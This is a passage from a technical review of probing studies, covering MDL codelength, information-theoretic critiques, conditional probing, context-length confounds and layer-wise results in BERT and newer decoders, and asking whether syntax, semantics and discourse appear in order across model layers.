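In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) replaced accuracy with a measure that also counts the effort needed to achieve it. They imagined that Alice has a dataset's vectors and labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and about 0.015 bits at 99%. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total must include the bits needed to give him one.

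They counted that cost in two ways. The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly, so a simple probe is cheap. In the online code, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and she uses hers to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat until Bob has the whole dataset:

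online codelength = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels in block i+1, given their vectors)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, and p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks. If a property is easy to extract from the vectors, the probe becomes accurate after training on only a few blocks, and the message is short.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with an MLP. On ELMo's word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the variational code needed 267 kilobits for the random tags and only 163 for the real ones. Codelength was also more stable than accuracy across random seeds. With one seed, accuracy on the real tags was higher in the first LSTM layer than in the second (97.48% against 97.31%), and with another it was lower (97.38% against 97.48%). The codelength was shorter for the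 first layer with all five seeds.

The first layer is therefore better for parts of speech when measured by codelength or accuracy, but not when measured by selectivity. However, in a second set of experiments with seven tasks, the best layer for entity types and for semantic relations depended on which of the two codes was used, although the differences were small.

Codelength also cannot rank tasks directly. At the first LSTM layer, parts of speech took 209 kilobits and semantic relations took 8, mainly because the part-of-speech dataset had about two million training labels and the relations dataset had 6,851. Dividing the number of bits needed to send the labels without a probe by the codelength corrects for dataset size. The resulting compression ratio was 54 for parts of speech and about 4 for both relations and coreference. These ratios measure how hard the labels are to predict, not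 how deep in the model the information is encoded.

### The argument that layers cannot add information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, questioned whether probing makes sense at all. They took its goal to be measuring the mutual information between a label T and a representation R,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. By the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, computing something from a sentence S cannot increase the information about its labels, so I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)). The team also assumed that BERT never gives two different sentences exactly the same vectors, which is almost certainly true of vectors with hundreds of real-valued entries. In principle one could then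 recover the sentence from its vectors, so nothing has been lost either, and

I(T; S) = I(T; BERT(S))

The same reasoning applies to any layer that keeps sentences distinct. Every such layer contains all the information in the text about syntax, meaning and discourse. Only layer 0 differs, and only for a probe that reads a single token, because tokens there have no context yet. By this measure, the linguistic levels have no order after the first layer.

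Pimentel and colleagues also rejected the preference for simple probes. A probe's average loss in bits equals the true remaining uncertainty plus a penalty for the probe's own errors. A better probe has a smaller penalty, so it gives a tighter estimate of that uncertainty. They see no difference between a probe that finds linguistic structure and one that learns the task.

They saw no reason to penalise memorisation either, since learning words is part of knowing a language. They also objected that a control task removes ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but it always has the same tag in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe alone. Its probe, which prompts the language model, scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags. It would therefore have ranked last in selectivity among the probes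 compared, contrary to the paper's other tests.

Pimentel and colleagues proposed replacing control tasks with control functions, which remove context from a representation so that researchers can measure how many bits of information the context adds. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText word embeddings, which ignore context, in eleven languages. BERT gave more information than fastText about parts of speech in only five languages, by at most 9%. It gave more about dependency labels in all eleven, by at most 12%. Belinkov cites *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) for the finding that control functions and control tasks are nearly equivalent ways of choosing a probe.

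In the other six languages, the measured gain for parts of speech was negative, which is impossible under the theory. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of training probes on finite data. Because of this difficulty, two representations with the same information can still differ in how easily a probe learns from them. They accepted this point and urged researchers to define ease of extraction more rigorously.

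### What defenders of probing reply

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) accept the theorem in *Conditional probing* but deny that probes should measure mutual information. An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the plain text does, but a reader without the key can use only the plain text. Similarly, a system that assigned every sentence a unique integer would match BERT's mutual information without analysing any of them.

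They use a measure called V-information, which counts only what a chosen family of functions, V, can extract. The remaining uncertainty about a label Y is the lowest average cost that any function in the family can achieve,

H_V(Y | R) = min over f in V of the average of −log f(Y | R)

and V-information is the reduction in uncertainty that R provides. If V contains every possible function, this becomes ordinary mutual information and Pimentel and colleagues' result returns. If V contains only linear probes, a layer can increase V-information by rearranging what it receives. The choice of probe then becomes a hypothesis about how the model stores a property. A statement such as "syntax peaks at layer 6" is incomplete until it names the family, because a nonlinear probe might find the same information at layer 3.

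Hewitt and colleagues also addressed the fading of word identity. Their method, conditional probing, gives the probe a token's layer-0 vector alongside its vector from the layer under study:

conditional performance = Perf([layer 0; layer ℓ]) − Perf([layer 0; zeros])

Conditional probing measures only what a layer adds to the word's own embedding, so a layer's score doesn't fall when it drops information the embedding already contains. In RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer encoder with essentially BERT's design, ordinary probing showed part-of-speech information declining in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the part of this information not available at layer 0 persisted much deeper. It also showed smaller differences between layers for dependency labels, but the results for entity types did not change. Correcting for one known bias can therefore change where parts of speech appear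 relative to entity types, two tasks whose order the hierarchy claim is supposed to predict.

Another reply is that the choice of probe may not matter much for comparisons. Belinkov notes that a few studies found higher accuracy with complex probes but similar relative trends. He calls this evidence somewhat anecdotal and adds that the trends can reverse when measured by selectivity. He also cites a study in which probes could learn a property that was useless for the model's training task, which gives reason to doubt that models use everything probes can read.

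V-information and codelength measure how easily a given type of probe can extract a property at each layer. This gives comparisons between layers a definite meaning, but it doesn't make results for different tasks comparable.

### How context length changes the ranking

Some tasks' examples may require more context than others'. Slobodkin and colleagues defined context length as the distance between the first and last tokens that a label concerns. For an entity, this is the length of the name, and for coreference, it runs from the start of one expression to the end of the other. They measured expected layers in BERT-base for Tenney and colleagues' tasks, except part-of-speech tagging. As they included examples with longer contexts, the expected layer rose for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and semantic relations.

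They then sorted the examples into four ranges of context length. In all four, dependencies had a lower expected layer than entity types. But dependencies have the higher expected layer if every dependency example spans nine or more tokens and every entity example spans three to five. The order of two tasks can thus reverse when examples of all lengths are combined, even though it is the same in every length range, which is known as Simpson's paradox. The comparison of constituents with semantic roles showed the same pattern.

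To correct for this, Slobodkin and colleagues gave both tasks the same mixture of lengths:

adjusted difference = Σ P(c | task 1) × [E(task 2, c) − E(task 1, c)]

The sum runs over context lengths c, P(c | task 1) is the share of task 1's examples with that length, and E is the expected layer. The adjusted difference was more than 50 times the original in one comparison, a change of 1.24 layers, and 86% smaller than the original in another, a change of 0.73 layers. BERT-base has only 12 layers, and several tasks in Tenney and colleagues' results differed by similar amounts.

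When they allowed every possible mixture of lengths for each task, they found that 196 of the 5,040 rankings of the seven tasks could occur, or about 4%. For example, semantic proto-roles and semantic relations could change places, but semantic roles and coreference could not. Many of the 196 require unnatural data, such as a corpus in which every dependency is long. The count shows how far a dataset could shift the order, but not how likely any ranking is.

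Slobodkin and colleagues illustrate two reversals, and in both, comparing examples of equal length gives the classical order, with dependencies before entity types and constituents before semantic roles. Tenney and colleagues had found entity types slightly before dependencies in BERT-large, and the lengths of the examples might explain that exception. So controlling for length doesn't always count against the hierarchy.

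Length is a confounder for some claims but not others. If the claim is that models move from local to global information, depth should reflect context length, and controlling for length removes the effect being studied. If the claim is that syntax comes before semantics because they are different kinds of information, the order should hold among examples of equal length.

### Where information first appears

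Kunz and Kuhlmann found that most of the gain in part-of-speech tagging comes in the first three layers. They calculated four scores for each layer. Two measure improvement over layer 0, and two measure improvement over the layer directly below. In each pair, the probe for one score uses only the layer itself, and the probe for the other also uses the baseline layer, as in conditional probing. The table shows the layer with the highest score, averaged over their seven BERT models, for a word's most common and rarer parts of speech and for its parent and grandparent in the syntax tree.

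| Score | Common tags | Rare tags | Syntactic parent | Grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement over layer 0 | 3.6 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| The same, with layer 0 supplied | 7.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Improvement over the layer below | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| The same, with the layer below supplied | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

On the usual measure, common and rare tags peak 2.5 layers apart. This gap shrinks to 0.3 layers when the probe also has layer 0, and most of what remains is due to the Turkish model, where the peaks were at layers 3 and 11. With layer 0 included, rare tags peaked earlier than common ones in four of the seven models.

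Kunz and Kuhlmann also calculated each layer's share of the total gain,

share of layer i = max(0, G_i) / Σ max(0, G_k)

where G_i is layer i's improvement when the probe also has the layer below, and the sum runs over all layers. The first three layers supplied 67% of the gain for parents and 61% for grandparents. This matches the expected order, and it held in five of the seven models. For parents, however, the share ranged from 27% in the Hebrew model to 79% in the Czech one. The models differ in training data and in some training details as well as in language, so the experiment can't identify the cause.

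They argue that local gains fit the idea of a pipeline better. In a hand-built system, the tagger's place is where it adds the tags, even if later programs keep them. The argument is persuasive, but a local gain need not mean that the model has computed anything new about a property. The residual stream lets information bypass layers, so the property can become less readable at one layer and more readable at the next without new computation. The shares also leave out losses, so if accuracy falls by four points and then recovers them, the recovery counts as a gain.

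### Difficulty, label sets and shortcuts

The first layer also has the advantage of being able to mix in neighbouring words, which even random weights do. Voita and Titov compared trained ELMo with a version that had trained word embeddings but random weights in both LSTM layers. The table shows accuracy in percent. Its last column, calculated from the other figures, gives the share of the trained model's improvement over layer 0 that the random network also achieved.

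| Task | Possible labels | Layer 0 | First layer, random | First layer, trained | Share from random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 48 | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 68% |
| Constituents | 30 | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 | 16% |
| Dependencies | 49 | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 | 72% |
| Entity types | 18 | 92.3 | 93.5 | 95.0 | 44% |
| Semantic roles | 66 | 81.1 | 84.4 | 91.9 | 31% |
| Coreference | 2 | 89.9 | 90.7 | 92.9 | 27% |
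| Semantic relations | 19 | 55.8 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 69% |

For dependencies, an untrained network produced nearly three quarters of the improvement. A probe can often identify the relation between two words once it has some information about the words around them, and a random network supplies that. A large gain at the first layer therefore isn't evidence that the model parses there. The share varies from 16% to 72% across tasks, so this effect makes some tasks appear to belong to lower layers much more than others. These figures come from a two-layer LSTM, and the shares in a Transformer may differ.

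The tasks also differ in how well word embeddings alone perform, from 92.3% on entity types to 55.8% on semantic relations. All the later layers together can add less than eight points on entity types, so a few hard examples can decide which layer scores highest. A task's apparent depth may therefore depend on which examples remain once the easy ones are solved.

The choice of labels also matters. Deciding whether two given expressions corefer is a different task from finding every expression in a text that refers to Maria. A coarser set of labels can remove the distinctions that need context, although this does not always change the results. Hewitt and colleagues probed ELMo with 17 broad part-of-speech tags and with a finer set made for English, and the two sets gave almost identical values at both LSTM layers.

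Researchers can also test a suspected shortcut by removing it from the data. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) used sentences that were grammatical but made no sense, so that a probe could not infer the phrase structure from plausible meanings. Probes on four Transformer models still performed well. This supports the view that the models represent phrase structure separately from meaning, but the probes could still have used other shortcuts.

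### A worked example

Invented scores for two tasks in a six-layer model show how much the choice of measure can matter even when the data are fixed.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 80 | 90 | 92 | 93 | 94 | 93 | 90 |
| Task B | 50 | 75 | 77 | 77 | 77 | 78 | 76 |

Task A peaks at layer 4 and task B at layer 5, so by peak layer A comes first.

The expected layer requires cumulative scores. Suppose that a probe with access to several layers does as well as the best of them. The cumulative scores for A are then 80, 90, 92, 93, 94, 94 and 94, with improvements of 10, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0. For B, the improvements are 25, 2, 0, 0, 1 and 0. Weighting each layer by its improvement gives

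A: (1×10 + 2×2 + 3×1 + 4×1) / 14 = 21/14 = 1.50

B: (1×25 + 2×2 + 5×1) / 28 = 34/28 ≈ 1.21

B now comes first, even though it peaks later, because it improves by 25 of its 28 points at layer 1, compared with 10 of 14 for A.

A third common measure is the first layer at which a task reaches 95% of its maximum. The thresholds are 89.3 for A and 74.1 for B, and the tasks tie because both reach them at layer 1. But the choice of 95% is arbitrary. At 98%, B comes first, reaching its threshold at layer 2 while A reaches its own at layer 3. At 99%, A comes first again, at layer 4 compared with layer 5 for B.

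These calculations are all correct, but the peak depends on one-point differences that a new random seed could reverse, and the expected layer depends mostly on how poorly the probe does with the embeddings alone. If B's score at layer 0 were 74 instead of 50, its expected layer would be (1 + 4 + 5) / 4 = 2.5, and A would come first on that measure too, even though the scores above layer 0 were the same.

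### What a ranking claim should report

A claim that one level precedes another needs more than a peak layer for each task. At a minimum, it should report:

- the score at every layer, including layer 0, with the variation between random seeds, so that readers can see whether a peak stands out from its neighbours;
- the order under at least one measure of where information is most readable and one of where it first appears;
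- the type and size of the probe, and whether a larger or smaller one gives the same order;
- results for the same architecture with random weights, and for a control task that matches the most likely shortcut;
- the order among examples of equal context length, or a reason for treating length as part of the claim;
- the number of labels, the number of training examples and the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, for each task;
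- for each pair of tasks, the number of separately trained models in which the order holds.

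## Do newer and larger models show the same order?

The BERT studies covered models with 12 or 24 layers, nearly all encoders. Researchers have since probed decoders with up to 80 layers, some trained on more than a thousand times as much text as BERT. But most newer studies test only one part of the hierarchy, such as word forms or word meanings, and they use different models, probes and tasks.

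### Word identity and inflection in 25 models

Li and Subramani made the broadest comparison, covering 25 models with 110 million to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and 12 to 48 layers. The models include BERT and a later encoder, DeBERTa, as well as GPT-2 and newer decoders such as Pythia, OLMo 2, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. Six of the 25 were made by training another model in the set further, mostly to follow instructions.

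They gave each model whole sentences and took the residual-stream vector at the last piece of a chosen word. One probe predicted the word's lexeme, or dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"), and another predicted its inflection, such as past tense or plural. The table shows the percent accuracy of linear probes on English at five relative depths. For inflection, it gives only the lowest and highest of the five.

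| Model | Lexeme, 0% depth | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Inflection, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 | 93.4–97.7 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 91.4 | 80.5 | 67.3 | 48.2 | 30.9 | 93.9–98.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | 90.6 | 82.7 | 73.7 | 69.0 | 60.9 | 91.5–97.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 98.0 | 92.8 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 77.2 | 94.2–98.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 94.4 | 81.7 | 69.4 | 79.2 | 72.8 | 93.6–97.4 |
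| OLMo 2 7B | 83.2 | 88.3 | 75.5 | 80.8 | 76.3 | 89.7–97.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.6 | 95.2 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 78.1 | 91.5–97.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 | 91.2–97.6 |

In all 20 models with English results, word identity was harder to read at the top of the model than at the bottom. Accuracy dropped by about 60 points in DeBERTa but only 7 in OLMo 2. In the older models (BERT, DeBERTa, GPT-2 and Pythia), it fell at every step. But in all ten models from the newer Gemma 2, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, it rose again by 2 to 12 points between 50% and 75% depth.

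Some pairs of models help to separate the effects of size and age. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and GPT-2 XL has 48, but their lexeme curves are almost parallel when plotted against relative depth, with the larger model 7 to 9 points higher throughout. So in this family, the loss of word identity was spread over more layers in the deeper model. Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B both have 28 layers, and the 7B model was 7 to 18 points higher at every depth. Part of the larger models' advantage may come from the probe, however, because their longer vectors give a linear probe more dimensions to use.

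Inflection has no clear place in the order. Its accuracy stayed between 89.7% and 98.2% at all five depths in all 20 models. Accuracy peaked at 25% depth in eleven models, 50% in six and 75% in three, often by a fraction of a point. Gemma 2 2B peaked at 25% depth (97.4%, compared with 97.2% at 75% depth), while its instruction-tuned copy peaked at 75% depth (97.2%, compared with 97.1% at 25% depth). Ranking by peak layer would therefore place inflection early in one model and late in the other, even though the two models are nearly identical.

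The flat curves are also weaker evidence about the models than they might seem, because many word forms reveal their own inflection. Probes were already about 90% to 94% accurate at 0% depth, and the rest of the model added 3 to 7 points. Li and Subramani also probed saved copies of Pythia from different stages of training, starting with the first step, when the weights are still almost random, and they describe accuracy on inflection as uniformly high across those copies. A probe can evidently do well on this task with little help from what the model has learned.

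Selectivity rises as word identity fades, as it did in Hewitt and Liang's ELMo results. In BERT-base, selectivity for inflection rose from 0.35 at the bottom layer to 0.61 at the top, mostly because accuracy on the control task fell from about 59% to 34%. Selectivity alone would make morphology a late property, even though accuracy on the real task rose by less than 2 points. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy on the control task and lexeme accuracy both dipped at 50% depth and recovered at 75%, and selectivity for inflection peaked where word identity was weakest.

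Selectivity for lexemes was low everywhere. Li and Subramani conclude that the high early accuracy comes mostly from surface correlations, so "lexical information comes first" means here that probes can recognise word forms in the early layers, not that those layers group "walk" with "walked". They also point out that there are far more lexemes than inflectional categories, and that rare words cause many of the errors. The lexeme task may therefore simply be harder, which could explain part of the gap between the two tasks.

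Li and Subramani tested only six models in each of the other five languages (Chinese, French, German, Russian and Turkish), but the general pattern was similar. Turkish differed most. Its lexeme accuracy fell from 95% to 25%, while accuracy in Russian and Chinese was still 60% to 80% in the later layers. Turkish builds words from long chains of suffixes, which produces many rare forms, and they found that its results depended most strongly on word frequency. The steepness of a decoding curve can therefore depend on the test language as well as the model.

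They also compared the residual stream with the output of the attention heads. In the middle layers, probes recovered the lexeme about 60% to 90% of the time from the stream, but only about 20% to 40% of the time from attention outputs. Word identity seems to persist in the upper layers largely because the stream carries it there.

Models with similar decoding curves can organise their vectors very differently. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, a few directions accounted for nearly all the variation among the middle-layer vectors, because a few entries had become extremely large. The largest entry reached about 8,000 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in the Llama model. BERT, DeBERTa, Gemma 2, OLMo 2 and Llama compressed their vectors gradually. These two groups differ from those in the lexeme curves, since variation is concentrated in a few directions in both Qwen2.5 and Pythia, but only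 Qwen2.5 regains word identity afterwards.

### The version that claimed the whole hierarchy

Li and Subramani first posted the same paper in June 2025, and the third version, from August, had a title about "Lexical Identity and Inflectional Morphology". The October version, *Echoes of BERT*, used eight English tasks to make a much broader claim, that modern models keep the old arrangement, with syntax in the early layers, semantics in the middle and discourse in the late layers.

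The version published in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, uses the August title again, but with "Features" in place of "Morphology". Li and Subramani's abstract now covers only word identity and inflection. The main text of the matching preprint doesn't report the eight-task comparison or explain its absence. It credits earlier research with finding the hierarchy in BERT and GPT-2, and concludes that models converge on robust representations of "core morphological properties".

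Li and Subramani have not called this a retraction, and papers change scope for many reasons. In the acknowledgements, they thank reviewers for suggesting the extension to several languages, which may have taken the space, though they don't say so. The October claim remains the most direct statement that the full order holds in modern decoders, but they left it out of the peer-reviewed version. Anyone citing the paper for the full hierarchy should name the October version. The versions share an address, so a stored copy may differ from the one cited.

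### Features of word meaning in ten models

In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) tested larger decoders and more aspects of meaning. They used 58 word features, most of them human ratings or behavioural measurements. Some concern usage, such as how often a word occurs or how quickly people recognise it. Others concern meaning, such as whether a word is pleasant, concrete or linked to bodily movement.

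Five of their ten models are encoders with 24 layers, including BERT-large. The other five are decoders with 14 to 32 billion parameters and 24 to 64 layers. From a set of 9,966 English words, they drew random samples of 4,000 and trained a linear probe for every combination of feature, model and layer. They obtained the word vectors in three ways:

- isolated, with the word as the only input;
- template, with the word in the question "What is the meaning of the word …?";
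- averaged, with the mean of the word's vectors in 50 sentences taken from web text.

They scored each probe by R², the share of the variation in the ratings that it explained, and then subtracted the R² of a probe trained on shuffled ratings. To summarise a feature's depth in one number, they calculated

centre of mass = Σ (ℓ/L) · (S_ℓ − S_min) / Σ (S_ℓ − S_min)

where S_ℓ is the selectivity at layer ℓ, S_min is its lowest value in any layer, and L is the number of layers. This resembles Tenney and colleagues' centre of gravity, but the weights come from the scores of separate probes instead of one probe's learned mixture.

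Tikhomirova and Wulff found that changing how word vectors were extracted could matter about as much as changing the model or the architecture. Both kinds of context raised selectivity for all 58 features, by a median of 0.112. The curves for isolated words peaked later and were more uneven. With context, the curves were so flat that much of each network reached 80% to 90% of the best score.

They also found that the models shared an order, in which frequency and other properties of usage had an earlier centre of mass than pleasantness, concreteness and social meaning. With averaged vectors, the rank correlation between models (Spearman's ρ, which has the same scale as Kendall's τ) was above 0.30 for every pair. It exceeded 0.70 for some pairs of encoders and some pairs of decoders.

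These correlations are good evidence that the models' feature orders are related, but they allow many exceptions. If the depths were roughly normally distributed, a ρ of 0.30 would mean that two models put about 60% of feature pairs in the same order and disagreed about the other 40%, whereas chance would give 50% agreement. A ρ of 0.70 would mean about 75% agreement.

The 58 features also overlap. Ten measure frequency, and several others partly measure it too, because people recognise common words faster and rate them as more familiar. Tikhomirova and Wulff repeated the analysis without frequency and semantic diversity (how varied a word's contexts are), and the correlations persisted, so they don't come only from those features. The repeated analysis doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from one broad contrast between common words and particular kinds of meaning.

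The centre of mass can make small differences look important. Because the formula subtracts the lowest score, a curve that varies only between 0.58 and 0.60 can have the same centre as one that climbs from 0.10 to 0.60. With curves this flat, one feature can have a reliably later centre than another and still be almost as readable at the earlier centre as at its own.

Their version of selectivity can also rise when a layer's vectors lead a probe to overfit badly, even if the probe predicts the real ratings no better. R² is negative when a probe's predictions are worse than always guessing the average, and the shuffled probes scored between −0.58 and −0.01. Subtracting these negative scores raises selectivity. The top fifth of the encoders' layers contained 7% of the best layers when ranked by selectivity, but 30% when ranked by plain R². In the decoders, the share was below 1% on both measures,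 so the finding that their last layers are poor places to read word meaning holds with either one.

Even so, the study doesn't test syntax or discourse. Every feature describes a word in general, and averaging over 50 contexts removes most of the differences between its uses. The study supports a shared progression from usage to meaning within vocabulary, but a model with that progression could process sentence structure before, after or alongside it.

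### From single objects to analogies in two Llama models

The hierarchy places wider processing above single words, and relations between words are closer to that wider processing. In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, Bogdan (2025) compared two decoders from Meta, the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B and the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. He gave them short texts that required information about one, two or four objects.

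For single objects, he used texts such as "An apple" and trained classifiers to predict 20 features, including whether the object is edible. For pairs, he trained them to predict whether an object is likely to be found in a scene, whether two objects are related, and whether an animal would eat a given food. In the food test, he trained the classifier on herbivores and tested it on carnivores, or the reverse, so memorising which foods go with which animals would not have helped.

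The four-object texts were analogies such as "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken". In the harder version, the invalid analogies had the last two objects swapped. Both halves still contained a related pair, so only comparing the halves could reveal the mistake. The table shows where the classifiers did best in the smaller model.

| Information | Best layers of 28 | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
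| Features of one object | 2–7 | 0.07–0.25 |
| Relations between two objects | 8–12 | 0.29–0.43 |
| Analogies between four objects | 10–15 | 0.36–0.54 |

This is a graded order from less to more combined information, as expected from the hierarchy. The gap between single objects and pairs is clear. The gap between pairs and analogies is smaller, and Bogdan describes it as more subtle. Some of the datasets were also small, with 60 pairs of related or unrelated words and 50 original analogies.

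In the 70-billion-parameter model, by contrast, performance peaked twice in all four of the relation and analogy tests that Bogdan repeated, first around layers 12 to 16 and again around layers 25 to 33. The two peaks were clearest in the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts. Bogdan gives the same two ranges for pairs and for analogies, so the small gap between them in the smaller model is not visible here.

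Reporting only one peak layer would hide this pattern and make the comparison with the smaller model depend on which peak a researcher chose. The first peak, at layers 12 to 16, is close to the smaller model's peaks by layer number but much earlier by relative depth (0.15 to 0.20). The second is much later by layer number, but its relative depth (0.31 to 0.41) almost matches the smaller model's range for pairs.

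Bogdan attributes the second peak to scale. But he compared only one model of each size, and only the larger one had received instruction tuning, because Meta released Llama 3.3 only in that form. Testing an instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter model, or a 70-billion-parameter model without that tuning, would help to separate the effects of size and tuning.

There is some indirect evidence that tuning isn't the main cause. Li and Subramani compared six pairs of original and further-trained models. At the five reported depths, linear-probe accuracy within each pair differed by at most 5.5 points for word identity and 1.9 for inflection, so such training seems to preserve the broad shape of the accuracy curves. However, the largest of those models has 8 billion parameters, and the probes tested single words, so the result may not apply to analogies in a model nearly nine times as large.

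Another irregularity in the larger Llama model was that the information in its attention outputs zigzagged in roughly layers 40 to 70. A layer that strongly represented a relation was often followed by one that represented it weakly. The smaller model zigzagged too, but the high and low layers tended to coincide across tests only in the larger model, where the average correlation between tests was 0.31, compared with 0.06 in the smaller one. Bogdan interprets this as coordination between neighbouring layers. A study that samples only a few attention layers in a large model could get a different result if it moved its sample by one layer.

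### Information buried under later text

Bogdan then tested whether deeper layers cover a wider stretch of text. He added about 100 words of nearly identical filler after each original phrase and read the activations at the last word of the filler. The classifier still had to predict something about the original phrase, such as whether the two objects it named were related.

It performed well above chance, and the best layers moved deeper into the model. In the 70-billion-parameter model, information from the target phrase was strongest in the residual stream around layer 35, close to the second of the two peaks for short texts. Accuracy hardly changed when he put the filler before the target phrase instead, so the shift came from having to carry information across later words rather than from the longer input alone.

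This result fits the weak version of the hierarchy, in which models move from local to global information. It fits poorly with the idea that depth measures abstraction, an objection Bogdan himself makes. Whether a church and an organ are related is equally simple with or without 100 words after it, but it appears at different depths. The model can carry that fact to the last filler word only through attention, after representing it at an earlier token. This alone could push the peak deeper.

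The test also does not require the model to connect the first sentence with what follows, because the filler would read the same after any pair of objects. Late layers could be storing a compressed record of the preceding text without identifying how its clauses fit together.

Bogdan offers two explanations, which he calls speculative, for the overlap between the buried information and the second peak. The model may contain two hierarchies, one for phrases and sentences and another that uses the first's results to build a wider context. Alternatively, it may first analyse the phrase locally and then revise that analysis with global information. In either case, the model would not simply finish with local meaning and then move on.

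### Syntax in the newer decoders

The results so far don't establish where newer models handle syntax. Bogdan ran some grammar tests on the smaller Llama model but mentions them only in a footnote because he found them inconclusive. Past, present and future tense were easiest to distinguish in layers 3 to 5, and ungrammatical phrases such as "I are" stood out in layers 3 and 4. The difference between simple and perfect tenses, as in "I walked" and "I have walked", became steadily clearer until layer 14 and then stayed at that level.

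The first two results would support early syntax, but the third would not. All three are also partly about morphology. They show that a study could easily find early or late grammar depending on which contrast it tests, even within one model.

*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) uses the geometry of each layer's vectors, rather than a trained probe, to identify attracting and repelling tokens, which it calls magnets. In the early layers, the repelling magnets were overwhelmingly function tokens, meaning grammatical words such as "the" and "of". Repelling magnets were less often function tokens in deeper layers, and the magnets' polarities changed in the middle of the model. The researchers connect this pattern to the classical pipeline and report similar layer properties in BERT, GPT-2, Qwen, Gemma and Llama.

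Doing without a probe avoids the problems of probe size, memorisation and random seeds, but it doesn't justify calling the early pattern syntax. Function words are a small set of very common words, so a layer could separate them from other words by identity or frequency, without encoding their roles in the sentence. For the later stage, the researchers claim only that the geometry "hints at semantics". Their strongest result is that a geometric difference between types of word recurs across several families of models.

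Sentence structure often seems to appear somewhat deeper, in the middle layers, as in the Greek study *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* and much of the work that *The Grammar of Transformers* reviewed. However, Li and Subramani cite a 2024 study by He and colleagues in which GPT-2 captured syntactic structure within the first third of its layers. In that study, morphology was harder to decode than pure syntax, although the hierarchy places morphology below syntax.

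Some of this disagreement comes from the word "syntax", which can refer to the class of a word, its agreement with another word or the structure of a whole sentence. The curves also differ in the last layers, where Li and Subramani could still read inflection but sentence type was barely readable in the Greek study. Two grammatical properties can therefore change quite differently across the upper layers, and a single depth for syntax would misdescribe at least one of them.

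### How large the tested models are

There is less evidence for larger models. Li and Subramani's broad comparison stops at 8 billion parameters. Tikhomirova and Wulff reach 32 billion, but only for features of words. The largest model in any of these probing studies is the 70-billion-parameter Llama that Bogdan tested, and its results depart furthest from a steady progression. Bogdan suggests that the 405-billion-parameter Llama might show patterns that extend over several layers, but he did not test this.

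All of these models have weights that anyone can download. Outside researchers can't repeat the tests on closed frontier models, because probes need a model's internal activations and companies generally give the public access only to its outputs. The layer order in those closed models remains untested in public work.

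## Is discourse processed in the highest layers?

The claim that discourse is processed last rests mostly on coreference, one of several phenomena that linguists call discourse. Results for the others are mixed. Discourse information was easiest to extract at or near the top layer in some encoder models, but well below it in BERT and a large multilingual decoder.

Most of this evidence comes from three studies. Koto, Lau and Baldwin (*Discourse Probing of Pretrained Language Models*, 2021) probed seven models from the years just after BERT. Eichin, Liu and colleagues (*Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*, 2025) probed 23 decoders. Miao and Kan (*Discursive Circuits*, 2025) intervened on GPT-2 to find the connections it uses to complete a sentence.

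### Kinds of discourse task

| Kind | Question | Example | Results by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference | Do two expressions refer to the same thing? | In "Maria missed the bus, so she walked", "she" is Maria | Tenney and colleagues |
| Discourse relations | How does one clause bear on another? | Missing the bus is the reason for walking | Koto and colleagues; Eichin and colleagues; Miao and Kan |
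| Rhetorical structure | Which parts of a text belong together, and which part is central? | In "Maria walked. The bus had left, and taxis cost too much", the last two clauses together support the first | Koto and colleagues |
| Topic | What is a passage about, and where does that change? | "Maria walked. By the way, did you feed the cat?" | Eichin and colleagues |
| Coherence | Do the sentences make sense in this order? | "She walked instead. Maria missed the bus." seems out of order | Koto and colleagues |

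There is no strong reason to expect all five at the same depth. A model can often link two mentions of "Maria" by matching the word. A connective, such as "so" or "but", makes a discourse relation fairly easy to identify. Without one, as in "The bus had left. Maria walked", the reader has to infer the relation from knowledge about buses and commuting.

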